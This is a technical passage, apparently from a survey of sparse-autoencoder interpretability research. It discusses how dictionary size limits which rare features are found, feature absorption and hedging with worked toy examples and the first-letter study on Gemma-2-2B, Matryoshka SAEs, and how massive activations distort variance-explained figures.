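The training loss explains most of the effect. Suppose a concept appears with strength a along a direction that no other latent covers. Without a latent, each appearance adds a² to the squared error. With one, the strength that minimises the loss is a − λ/2, where λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty, and the loss falls by (a − λ/2)². If the concept appears on a fraction p of tokens, the latent lowers the average loss by

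$$p\,(a - \lambda/2)^2$$

as long as a is greater than λ/2. For a concept that is a thousand times rarer to be worth as much, the term in brackets would have to be about 32 times larger. A dictionary with limited room should therefore give its latents mainly to common concepts, and to rare ones only if their activations are unusually strong.

Templeton and colleagues suggest that the exact form of the threshold is connected with Zipf's law, the observed pattern that the nth most common item in a collection is about 1/n times as frequent as the most common. If the nth most common feature has frequency c/n, for some constant c, and the N alive latents go to the N most common features, then the rarest feature with a latent has frequency c/N. Ten times as many alive latents would then lower the threshold tenfold, which is consistent with the overlapping curves. If frequency fell with the square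 of the rank instead, the threshold would fall a hundredfold and the curves would not overlap.

So the measurements are consistent with Zipf's law, though Templeton and colleagues call the connection speculative. The law also doesn't determine c, so it doesn't explain why the threshold is so close to one over N rather than ten times higher or lower.

The recovery theorem of Peng and colleagues doesn't explain it either. The theorem guarantees that a dictionary with m latents recovers any feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features ranked below m. Under Zipf's law, where the nth most common feature has frequency c/n, this combined frequency shrinks very slowly. With a billion features, it falls only from 6.9c to 4.6c as the dictionary grows from one million to ten million latents, so the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows by only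 half. Peng and colleagues state their growth result for frequencies that fall faster than 1/n, and they suspect a stronger theorem is possible.

"Frequency" can also refer to how often a concept appears in the SAE's training data or in the model's. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text much like Sonnet's training text, so a concept that is rare in one is rare in the other. A missing latent could therefore mean that the SAE saw too few examples of the concept, or that Sonnet saw too few to form a separate feature, in which case no SAE would find one.

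### The cost of finding everything

Templeton and colleagues did not believe they had found anywhere near all of Sonnet's features, even in the one layer they studied, and thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short. They had no estimate of how many features there were and no way to tell when they had found them all. They also had some doubt about whether "all the features" was the right way to think about the problem. They wrote that extracting every feature from every layer would take much more compute than training the model.

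Training an SAE takes compute proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. If each latent needs a fixed number of examples of its concept, a dictionary that reaches concepts ten times rarer needs ten times as many latents and ten times as much data, and therefore a hundred times as much compute. By this arithmetic, going from 12 million alive latents to a billion would multiply the compute by about 7,000.

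Even this assumes that the share of alive latents stays the same, but it fell from 98% to 35% across the three dictionaries. The 34M dictionary had about 22 million apparently unused latents but no latent for four in ten boroughs, so a shortage of latents was not the immediate obstacle. A latent with a plain ReLU gets no gradient on inputs where it is inactive. Once it is inactive on all inputs, training cannot move it towards a missing concept unless the experimenter adds a way to revive it. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents. If it did, the same 34 million latents might represent rarer concepts, but training would still have to include enough examples of those concepts.

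They saw two ways to reduce the compute needed. One was to use less compute for each latent, perhaps with a mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of a network on each input. The other was to learn rare features from less data, perhaps by also using the model's gradients, which carry information about what affects its output.

### Olah's argument about features too rare to see

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the Sonnet study, made a more pessimistic argument two months later in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), notes that the company asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. He wrote that the team had found features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods with about 13 million latents. But Claude can also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and which streets cross. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks,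 which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer in the text. A hundred times 13 million is 1.3 billion, close to the dictionary size that the frequency threshold requires for one-in-a-billion concepts.

People are a similar case. Claude has learned who Olah is, but the team was far from finding a latent for him. He also suggested that some features may store memorised text, and that these could be extremely numerous and almost never active. On this view, most of a network's features may be so rare that nobody can ever extract them without a breakthrough. Olah called these features the "dark matter" of neural networks, a phrase that later papers use for the variance an SAE leaves unexplained. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first and then fainter ones, but may never reach a large part of the sky.

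Olah left open whether this limit is real, because some new form of dictionary learning might be orders of magnitude more efficient. He also granted that the rarest features matter less, since they are rarely active.

The weaker step is the inference that Claude has a feature for a coffee shop because it knows about the shop. Templeton and colleagues had already pointed out that the model can use several related features together to refer to one concept. If there were latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", together they would specify New York City. A coffee shop could also be represented by a combination of its street, its type of business and a few words from its name. A few latents chosen from 12 million can be combined in far more than a billion ways, so the model could know a billion things without having a billion features.

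Templeton and colleagues counted latents that single out a borough, but did not report whether the SAE's reconstruction still identified the boroughs without one. This could be tested by training one classifier to name the borough from the original activation and another to name it from the reconstruction. If accuracy stayed high on the reconstruction, the missing boroughs would be represented by combinations of other latents, whereas if it fell, the dictionary would have lost them. A third possibility is that a missing concept gets mixed into latents for things that often occur with it, which is known as feature hedging.

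Some evidence suggests that latents share topics. In the same set of notes, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson measured sensitivity, which is how often a latent fires when its concept is present. For each of four concepts, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rate the concept's relevance from 0 to 10. They then checked whether the corresponding latent fired anywhere in the relevant snippets. The latents did not fully match the broad concepts they were named after, and several latents together seemed to cover a topic. Turner and colleagues were unsure whether this explained all the gaps.

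About 20 million tokens did not contain enough snippets relevant to the Golden Gate Bridge, a famous landmark, to measure anything. The same method would need vastly more text for a coffee shop, so the features in Olah's argument are also the hardest to check for.

### Coverage since 2024

The open collections of dictionaries that followed in 2025 and 2026 mostly added models and layers, and their dictionaries are much smaller than 34 million latents. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) covers every layer of the five Gemma 3 language models, which have from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its usual dictionaries have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents. The single-layer SAEs reach a million latents, about the size of the smallest dictionary for Sonnet, only on the residual stream at four depths in each model. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*,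 He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, and the "millions" in the title refers to the whole collection.

If the threshold from Sonnet held for other models, a dictionary with a million alive latents would have latents for about half of the concepts that appear once in a million tokens. With 65,000 alive latents, that frequency would be once in 65,000 tokens. These are only guesses, since the threshold comes from a single model.

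In *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper on the DeepMind collection of the same name, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) list the size of the gap as an open problem. They note that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture, and ask whether anyone can measure how much is missing and how much it matters in practice. Their own measurements cover only the latents that the SAEs found, not concepts without a latent. Over about 51 million tokens, most of these latents fired rarely, with a long tail in the distribution of firing rates. In Gemma 3 1B, the rarer latents were also slightly easier for a language model to explain, which is encouraging.

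The closest thing to a newer coverage study is Peng and colleagues' October 2026 work, which used labelled word openings, cities and species. At each level of detail, they looked for the latent that best detected a label and measured its F1 score on held-out examples. The average score was highest at 65,000 or 131,000 latents, the two largest sizes they trained, which gives little reason to think coverage had reached a ceiling.

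They also found that larger dictionaries kept a similar number of broad latents and added a longer tail of narrow ones. By contrast, when they used k-means, a standard method that sorts data into a fixed number of groups, all the groups became smaller as their number grew. The common latents were also more likely to reappear in every larger dictionary. Both dictionary results are consistent with the Sonnet study's finding that extra latents tend to go to rarer things.

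But the embedding study measures a latent's frequency as the share of texts on which it fires, while the Sonnet study uses the share of tokens. The one-in-N threshold cannot be inferred from these results. Even the largest dictionary that Peng and colleagues trained has only about a ninetieth as many latents as were alive in the 34M dictionary.

### Training on the rare material

If rarity in the SAE's training data is the problem, one remedy is to train on different data. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes the Specialized SAE, which concentrates on one subject area, and *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how it works. The experimenter first uses text-retrieval tools to collect passages relevant to the chosen subject, so that its concepts are much more common in the training data than in ordinary text. The method then changes the loss so that badly reconstructed examples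 count for more. Where ordinary training minimises the average of the losses Lᵢ over a batch of N examples, a tilted loss has the form

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

The tilt t sets how strongly the worst examples dominate. Suppose nine common examples each have a loss of 1, and one example with a rare concept has a loss of 5. In an ordinary average, each example has a tenth of the weight. With t = 1, the rare example has a weight of e⁵/(9e + e⁵), or about 86%. Training then has a strong reason to spend a latent on it. (It would have the same reason if the example were merely garbled text, so the choice of passages matters.)

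Under the Sonnet threshold, retrieval could greatly reduce the dictionary size needed to find a rare concept. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens of general text might appear once in 100,000 tokens of specialist text, so a dictionary with about 100,000 alive latents could be enough to find it. This holds only if the threshold depends on the SAE's training data and the model has a feature for the concept, which the Sonnet study left open.

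Peng and colleagues kept the embedding model fixed and changed only the SAE's training data. Features that were common in both training sets were the most likely to appear in both dictionaries, as one would expect if a feature's frequency in the SAE's own data affects whether the SAE finds it. This evidence is incomplete, because these features were probably common in the embedding model's training data too.

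The Specialized SAE also requires someone to choose the subject beforehand. Researchers can use it to search for the missing London boroughs, but it is much less useful for finding a rare feature that nobody suspects. This is a serious limitation because the main attraction of SAEs is that they can reveal features nobody thought to look for.

### Rare features in small systems

A check on a small model can easily miss both dead latents and the problem of rare concepts. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports an average of one dead latent for a ReLU SAE and none for a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, a small language model with activations of 768 numbers. The dictionaries were four times that size, with about 32 active latents per input. A researcher who tested only at this scale would not learn that 65% of a dictionary's latents can be dead.

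A dictionary with few dead latents can still waste capacity on duplicates. The ReLU dictionaries had about 247 duplicates among their 3,072 latents. MP-SAE, another method in the same comparison, had no dead latents but about 874 duplicates, which left only 72% of its dictionary usable. Counting duplicates as alive would overstate how many different concepts a dictionary can cover.

Even a small experiment can produce many unused latents. *ELROND* (2026) applies SAEs to gradients from a diffusion model, a type of model that generates images. All the training examples concerned one concept, "monster". As the dictionary grew from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, the number that were ever active rose only from 1,497 to 9,228, and their share fell from 73% to 14%. The experiment had just 50,000 examples, fewer than the number of latents in its largest dictionary, so a shortage of data may explain part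 of the fall. An experimenter could test this with little compute by keeping the dictionary size fixed and adding data to see whether the unused latents become active.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares latents with human labels on bird photographs. For the label "purple underparts", none of the four images retrieved through the best-matching latent showed such a bird. The paper's explanation is that the dataset contained too few of these birds for the SAE to learn the concept. That is plausible, and adding more photographs of these birds would test it.

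None of these systems has a known list of rare features, so we can't measure what fraction of them an SAE has found. *Position* (2025) describes a synthetic dataset that comes closer, with 400,000 true features in 50,000 clusters. To imitate language, the dataset combines two power laws, so feature frequency falls at different rates in different parts of the ranking. *Position* trained TopK SAEs with 80 to 10,000 latents, three at each size, and measured which latents the three runs shared. With 1,000 latents, the link between how often a latent fires and how reliably it reappears across runs was clearer than in the smaller dictionaries.

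Agreement between runs depended on the number of latents relative to the number of clusters above a given frequency. If 2,000 clusters are more common than some level, a dictionary of 10,000 latents has five for each of them, while one of 1,000 has only half a latent each. A dictionary can therefore have more than enough latents for common features and far too few for rare ones. The same is true for Sonnet, but the testbed's builder knows how many features there are at every frequency. Agreement does not show that the SAEs found the true features, since three SAEs could agree on the same wrong mixture. Knowing the true features would also allow a more direct measurement, the share of them recovered at each frequency. For Sonnet, that share is available only for a few hundred concepts with convenient names.

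## Why do learned features mix concepts that occur together?

Some concepts have their own latent, but the latent does not match the concept exactly. In feature absorption, the latent fails to fire on some cases it seems to cover. In feature hedging, the latent's direction includes part of another concept that tends to occur with the first. Both faults arise because concepts in text do not occur independently. For example, every instance of the word "short" starts with S, and most mentions of Detroit are also mentions of an American city.

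### A latent that misses its own examples

Suppose a model has one feature for words that start with S, with direction p, and another for the word "short", with direction c. The "short" feature fires only when the S feature also fires, so we call it the child and the S feature its parent. Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors, and let both features fire with strength 1. The activation is then p on most S words and p + c on "short".

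An SAE with one latent for each feature reconstructs "short" with two latents at strength 1, so L0 is 2 and the L1 penalty is 2λ. But the child latent can also point along p + c. Because its decoder column has length one, it then needs a strength of √2, or about 1.41. This reduces L0 to 1 and the penalty to 1.41λ, and the reconstruction is still perfect. The parent latent must not fire on "short", because the SAE would then add p twice, but it still fires on every other S word.

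The arithmetic is the same as for the blue square, but absorption needs no extra latents. Absorption is also harder to notice, because the parent latent still points exactly along p and all its strongest examples are words that start with S.

Simple encoder weights produce this pattern. With encoder weights p − c, the parent latent outputs 1 on an ordinary S word and 0 on "short". With encoder weights √2 times c, the child latent outputs 0 on the ordinary S word and √2 on "short". The parent's encoder therefore subtracts the child direction, which its decoder doesn't include, and the child's decoder adds the parent direction, which its encoder doesn't use.

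Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave the effect its name and proved that it lowers the loss. They let the child's decoder column be c + δp, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent latent then has strength 1 − δ on "short", and the reconstruction is perfect at every δ. If we charge each latent for the length of its column, the penalty on "short" is

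$$\lambda\left[(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\,\right]$$

The penalty falls from 2λ at δ = 0 to 1.62λ at δ = 0.5 and 1.41λ at δ = 1. (The published proof leaves the column's length out of the penalty, so its value falls from 2 to 1.) The penalty never rises as δ increases from 0 to 1, so training can move from separate latents to full absorption in small steps. It falls for every λ above zero, so lowering λ reduces the pressure toward absorption without removing it.

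A parent can also replace its children altogether. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for this outcome, in which latents for apple, banana and pear collapse into one shared direction for fruit. Their loss charges λ for each active latent, whatever its strength. Suppose k children are active at once, and each has a component of length α that the shared direction does not cover. Using k child latents costs kλ and leaves no error, while using one parent latent costs λ and leaves a squared error of kα². The parent alone is cheaper when

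$$\lambda > \alpha^2\,\frac{k}{k-1}$$

With three active children and α = 0.5, the switch occurs at λ = 0.375. On synthetic data built to these assumptions, Zhang and colleagues found the switch within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings they tried.

### The first-letter study

Spelling is one of the few subjects on which researchers can check a real language model's latents against known answers, because anyone can see which letter a token starts with. Chanin and colleagues used it to measure how well latents cover a concept. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with a few words, each followed by its first letter, and then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, then looked for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe.

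They tested hundreds of SAEs. Most came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's first open collection, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. They also trained some on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, on layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not fire on the token "short", which both the probe and the model handle correctly. Latent 1085 fires there instead, and it responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word. Its cosine similarity to the S probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally would, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

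Because similar directions alone do not establish that the model uses latent 1085 to spell the word, Chanin and colleagues set the latent to zero and measured how far the model's score for the right letter fell relative to its average score for the wrong ones. The effect was far larger than for any other latent. When they repeated the test after removing only the part of latent 1085 along the probe's direction, the effect disappeared. This is strong evidence that the latent for one word had taken over the information about its first letter.

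To measure how often this happens, they followed four steps:

1. Find the main latents for each letter. A second or third latent counts if adding it to a classifier raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. List the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. For each of these tokens (or a random 200, if a letter has more), estimate the effect of switching off each active latent.
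4. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity to the probe above 0.025.

The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe gets right. It misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent fires weakly instead of not at all, so it probably underestimates the problem. It also works only up to layer 17. By about layer 18, the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so changing the original token no longer has much effect.

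Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. They plotted the rates by layer, L0 and letter but gave no overall average. The rates differed widely between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers. Rates were higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents.

Allowing several main latents per letter separates absorption from harmless feature splitting. In one SAE, the letter L had a latent for "L" and another for "l", and a researcher who finds both can combine them without losing anything. Latent 6510 can't be fixed this way, because nothing about it shows that "short" is an exception. Anyone using a latent to detect something more serious, such as deception, would have the same problem.

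Changing the dictionary's width or sparsity did not solve the problem, and no SAE matched the probe at any setting. A wider dictionary has more room for latents tied to single words, and each of these can absorb a letter. Allowing more latents to be active reduced absorption, but the main latents then fired on many words with the wrong letter. The average F1 score was best when L0, the average number of active latents, was about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The best L0 also varied by letter. Some letters did best at 30 to 50, while a rare letter such as Z did best at the lowest L0 available.

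The effect of L0 fits the embedding study by Peng and colleagues, in which a lost general latent for the letter "a" came back when more latents could be active.

The missing cases also matter when researchers try to change a model's behaviour. Chanin and colleagues zeroed the latent for a word's true first letter and activated the latent for a different one, to test whether the model would output the new letter. With the best SAEs, the average effect was substantial, but some words switched completely and others were unaffected. Absorption would produce this pattern, because zeroing an already inactive latent does nothing, but the researchers did not trace the failures to absorption.

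### From the language model to a toy with four features

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a very simple setup, with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. One feature fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered each one perfectly.

They then changed only one rule, so that feature 1 could fire only when feature 0 did, and kept feature 1's overall rate at 5%. The latent for feature 0 now fired when feature 0 was present alone but not when feature 1 was present too, while the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. The two features that were still independent were recovered as perfectly as before.

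The toy model came after the discovery of absorption. The workshop abstract of *A Is for Absorption* presents the effect as a finding from the first-letter task, and the later NeurIPS abstract adds the explanation in terms of hierarchy and sparsity. In the full paper, the description of the toy model refers back to the odd firing pattern already seen in real SAEs. A four-feature toy model could have revealed the problem from the start with almost no effort, but only if someone had thought to make one feature depend on another. A researcher who ran only the version with independent features would have seen a perfect score and had no reason to look further.

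Once Chanin and colleagues knew what to build into their toy models, they could use them to study when absorption is only partial. In one variant, they let the strength of the parent feature vary slightly. The table shows how strongly the latents fired on different inputs.

| Parent feature | Child feature | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
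| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

A latent of length one that fires at 1.27 can supply 1 unit of the child feature and about 0.78 of the parent feature. The parent latent then supplies the rest of the parent feature, which is 0.22 in one case and 0.12 in another. When the parent feature drops to 0.75, nothing is missing and the parent latent does not fire. A latent in a language model may therefore fire weakly on its exceptions, and the strict absorption rate would not count those cases.

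The mixing also occurs when the dependence is imperfect. When the child feature fired without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent still dropped to 0.67 on inputs that contained both.

Absorption also appeared in a TopK-style SAE, which has no L1 penalty. The toy setup had 12 features, including one parent-child pair, and the SAE could use two latents per input on average. At the stated firing rates, an average input contained 2.14 features, slightly more than the SAE could represent separately. Merging the child with its parent lowers this average to 1.90, just within the limit. Absorption can therefore happen without an L1 penalty, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would happen if the limit were high enough to represent the features separately.

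### One latent for two features

Narrowing the dictionary until "short" has no latent of its own reduces absorption, but it creates a different fault, which appears even in the smallest possible SAE.

Suppose a parent feature fires on 20% of inputs and a child feature fires on 5%, always together with the parent. Their directions are perpendicular, and each fires with strength 1. The SAE has a single latent. To keep the math simple, its encoder and decoder share the same direction (tied weights), and it has no biases or sparsity penalty. The task is then to find the direction that minimizes the average squared error.

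We might expect this to be the parent's direction, since the parent is four times as common. But the answer is the top eigenvector of the matrix that records how often each feature, and each pair of features, is active:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.20 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top left entry is the parent's frequency, the bottom right is the child's, and the other two are how often both occur together. The top eigenvector is about (0.96, 0.29), so the latent contains a good deal of the child.

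Squared error weights large mistakes heavily, so a latent can lower its average error by accepting a small error on many inputs to reduce a large error on a few. A latent that points exactly along the parent has no error when the parent is alone, which happens on 15% of inputs, and a squared error of 1 when both features are present, which happens on 5%. Its average error is 0.05. The mixed latent has an error of 0.08 when the parent is alone and 0.44 when both are present, for an average of 0.035, which is 30% lower.

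Leaving out the bias distorts the result, because the calculation then gives a mixed direction even for independent features. Subtracting the average activation first, which is roughly what a bias allows, removes that mixing completely. In the parent-child example, the child's share after this subtraction is about a third of the parent's, so the hedging there isn't just an effect of leaving out the bias.

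Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained actual one-latent SAEs, with biases, on two features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the latent matched the more common one, and the decoder bias picked up part of the other. When the parent fired on 25% of inputs and the child on a fifth of those, the latent's similarity to the child was about a quarter of its similarity to the parent. (The simplified calculation predicts 0.24 for these rates.)

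They also tried features that were only correlated. When each feature made the other more likely, the latent included a positive amount of the less common one. A strong enough L1 penalty could prevent this, because the mixture made the latent fire on extra inputs, which increased the penalty. When each feature made the other less likely, the latent included a negative amount of the less common one. The penalty did not help here, because a negative component causes no extra firing. The penalty also did not help with the parent and child features, because the child never appears without the parent.

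With a second latent, the SAE recovered both features exactly in the correlated pairs. But for a parent and child feature, a second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| What drives it | the reward for sparsity | the reward for low reconstruction error |
| Relation needed between the features | one occurs only, or nearly only, with the other | any correlation, positive or negative |
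| Latents available | one for each feature | too few |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | worse | better |
| Trace in the weights | encoder and decoder differ | encoder and decoder change alike |

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that only the reconstruction term in the loss is tied directly to the underlying model's behaviour. Yet this term also produces bad latents, because it causes hedging. Improving the sparsity penalty therefore could not remove both hedging and the fault that sparsity causes.

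### Looking for hedging without an answer key

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso measured hedging in language models indirectly. If an existing latent contains part of a missing feature, giving that feature its own latent should remove that part. They added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. They also continued training the original SAE on the same text, so that any difference between the two would come from the new latents. Then they measured how far the old latents' decoder directions had moved along those of the new latents, and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. They used the decoder because absorption changes the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder.

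The SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B ranged from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much worse in the narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell steeply as width increased, but no SAE reached zero. The layer made little difference, and a very low L0 increased hedging only slightly. SAEs with an L1 penalty hedged less than BatchTopK SAEs, which use a form of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents instead of the exact number. This fits the toy model, where the L1 penalty could suppress some of the mixing.

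In one case, a latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents learned to fire on code that loads style sheets into web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking style sheets. Because "rel" can also link other things, the old latent appears to represent a broader parent feature that had included part of the child feature's direction.

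The scores help compare SAEs but do not measure the share of latents that are wrong. They depend on how many latents the experimenter adds, and they kept rising until about 250 had been added. They also cover only the features that the new latents happened to find. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso still expect hedging to be normal in language models, because even very large dictionaries miss features and nearly every feature is correlated with some others. If they are right, a London borough without its own latent may be partly mixed into latents for other things that appear in the same text.

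### Too few active latents

An SAE can hedge even when it has a latent for every feature, if it cannot use enough of them at once. For example, suppose a TopK SAE can use only one latent per input, and two perpendicular features sometimes occur together. If its latents match the true feature directions, it reconstructs only one of the features in a joint input, so the squared error is 1. Turning each latent 10 degrees towards the other lowers the error on joint inputs to 0.66 and raises the error on single-feature inputs from 0 to 0.03. The mixed dictionary therefore has lower average error unless single-feature inputs are more than about 11 times as common as joint inputs. Even then, a smaller turn would help, because as the angle shrinks, the added error on single-feature inputs shrinks faster than the improvement on joint inputs.

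Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with five features in 20 dimensions. Inputs had two active features on average, so the true L0 was 2, and one feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five perfectly. When they started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the four features each acquired a positive component of the fifth. When they reversed the correlations, these components became negative.

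Negative mixing may be the bigger problem in language, where most pairs of topics seldom appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of the Harry Potter feature, simply because the two topics rarely occur together.

In a larger toy model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with its L0 set to 11 again recovered every feature. With an L0 of 18, the SAE mixed some features but still learned many correctly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong, but the SAE's mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error, so training won't settle on it from any starting point.

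This undermines a standard way of comparing SAEs, plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the method with the lower curve. Below the true L0, researchers using such a plot would reject a perfect SAE in favour of one with no correct latents. An L0 that is too low early in training can also cause errors that persist after it is raised. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAE found the true features when they lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when they raised it from 2 to 11.

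The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so they looked for a sign of it in the decoder. Latents that have taken in parts of the same features should point in more similar directions. They averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents, and in the toy model this average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 chosen this way matched the one at which single latents best detected labelled concepts. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

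The evidence for that conclusion is encouraging but weaker than the toy results, because it is a match with detection scores rather than with known features. A language model may also have no single correct L0, since the best value in the first-letter task differed from letter to letter.

### Matryoshka SAEs

A wide dictionary leads to absorption and a narrow one to hedging. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train both kinds together, one inside the other like Russian dolls. They choose a series of sizes, m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, and require the first m₁ latents to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors from all the levels:

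$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x - \hat{x}_{m_i}\|_2^2$$

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. (The full loss includes a small extra term to revive dead latents, and some versions add a sparsity penalty.)

The S words show how this discourages absorption. Suppose the inner dictionary contains the latent for S and the outer one adds the latent for "short". If the S latent fires on "short", the inner reconstruction lacks only c and its squared error is 1. If the S latent does not fire, the inner reconstruction is empty and its squared error is 2. Absorption now adds 1 to the inner error each time "short" appears, because the inner dictionary cannot use the "short" latent, which has absorbed the S direction.

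Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on 20 features arranged in a tree, with 20 latents. An ordinary SAE absorbed parent features into their children, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the features with only slight overlap. They then tested it on a four-layer transformer trained on simple children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general female-word latent that still fired on "Lily". So a researcher can see absorption in quite a small language model, provided they compare several dictionary sizes.

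The dictionaries trained on Gemma-2-2B have 65,536 latents, 2,048 of them in the smallest inner level. The table compares these dictionaries with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 40.

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter, on average | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The absorption score is a later variant of the one used in the first-letter study, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable. Within the table, though, there is a large improvement with only a small loss of accuracy. Training with five levels took about 50% longer.

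The inner levels are prone to hedging, which these measures do not test for. If an inner dictionary has a latent for S words but none for "short", it has one latent for two features, and its error is lowest when the S latent contains some of "short". Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. They demonstrated this in a toy model and found that narrow SAEs hedge more on Gemma-2-2B, but they did not measure hedging in a Matryoshka SAE trained on a language model.

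Hedging adds a positive amount of the child to the parent latent's encoder and absorption adds a negative amount, so the right mixture could cancel them. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso gave each level's loss an adjustable weight. In a toy with one parent and three children, the inner level held a single latent, and its loss had weight β. A very large β produced hedging and a β of zero produced absorption, but at 0.25 the SAE was nearly perfect.

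On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used five levels and set the weight of each to a fixed multiple of the weight of the next level out. A multiple of about 0.75 did better than a standard Matryoshka SAE or an ordinary SAE at detecting concepts with single latents, avoiding splitting and removing one concept without disturbing others. It still scored well on absorption. But larger multiples did better on a closely related test, in which the experimenter removes a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession. The researchers could not fully explain the difference.

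The toy model made balancing look easier than it is, because its three children each fired on 15% of the parent's inputs. When Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso changed the rates to 2%, 20% and 50%, no single value of β balanced all three. At the best compromise, about 0.17, the parent latent still contained a little of the most common child and was slightly too weak on the rarest. Words that start with S differ in frequency far more than that, so a single weight per level is unlikely to balance them all. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but left this for later work.

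## What is in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct?

Absorption and hedging distort the latents that an SAE has learned. An SAE also fails to reconstruct part of almost every activation, and researchers measure the size of that part as the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here x̄ is the average activation. A perfect copy has an FVU of 0, and an SAE that always returned the average would have an FVU of 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that each of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, so each left at most 35% unexplained.

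Such percentages are hard to interpret when a single direction holds most of the variance. On some tokens, especially the first in a text, a few values in an activation are extremely large. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on ten language models and found that these values can concentrate up to 99.9% of the variance in one direction. The SAEs reconstructed that direction almost perfectly, so they explained most of the total variance however well they reconstructed the other directions. On Qwen-2.5-7B, they explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained.

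If the dominant direction accounts for a share w of the variance, the FVU in the other directions is about the reported FVU divided by 1 − w. With w at 90%, a reported FVU of 3% would mean about 30% in the other directions. Even in Gemma 2 9B, which had the lowest share of the ten models (70%), the FVU in the other directions is about 3.3 times the reported one.

### A scaling law with a constant term

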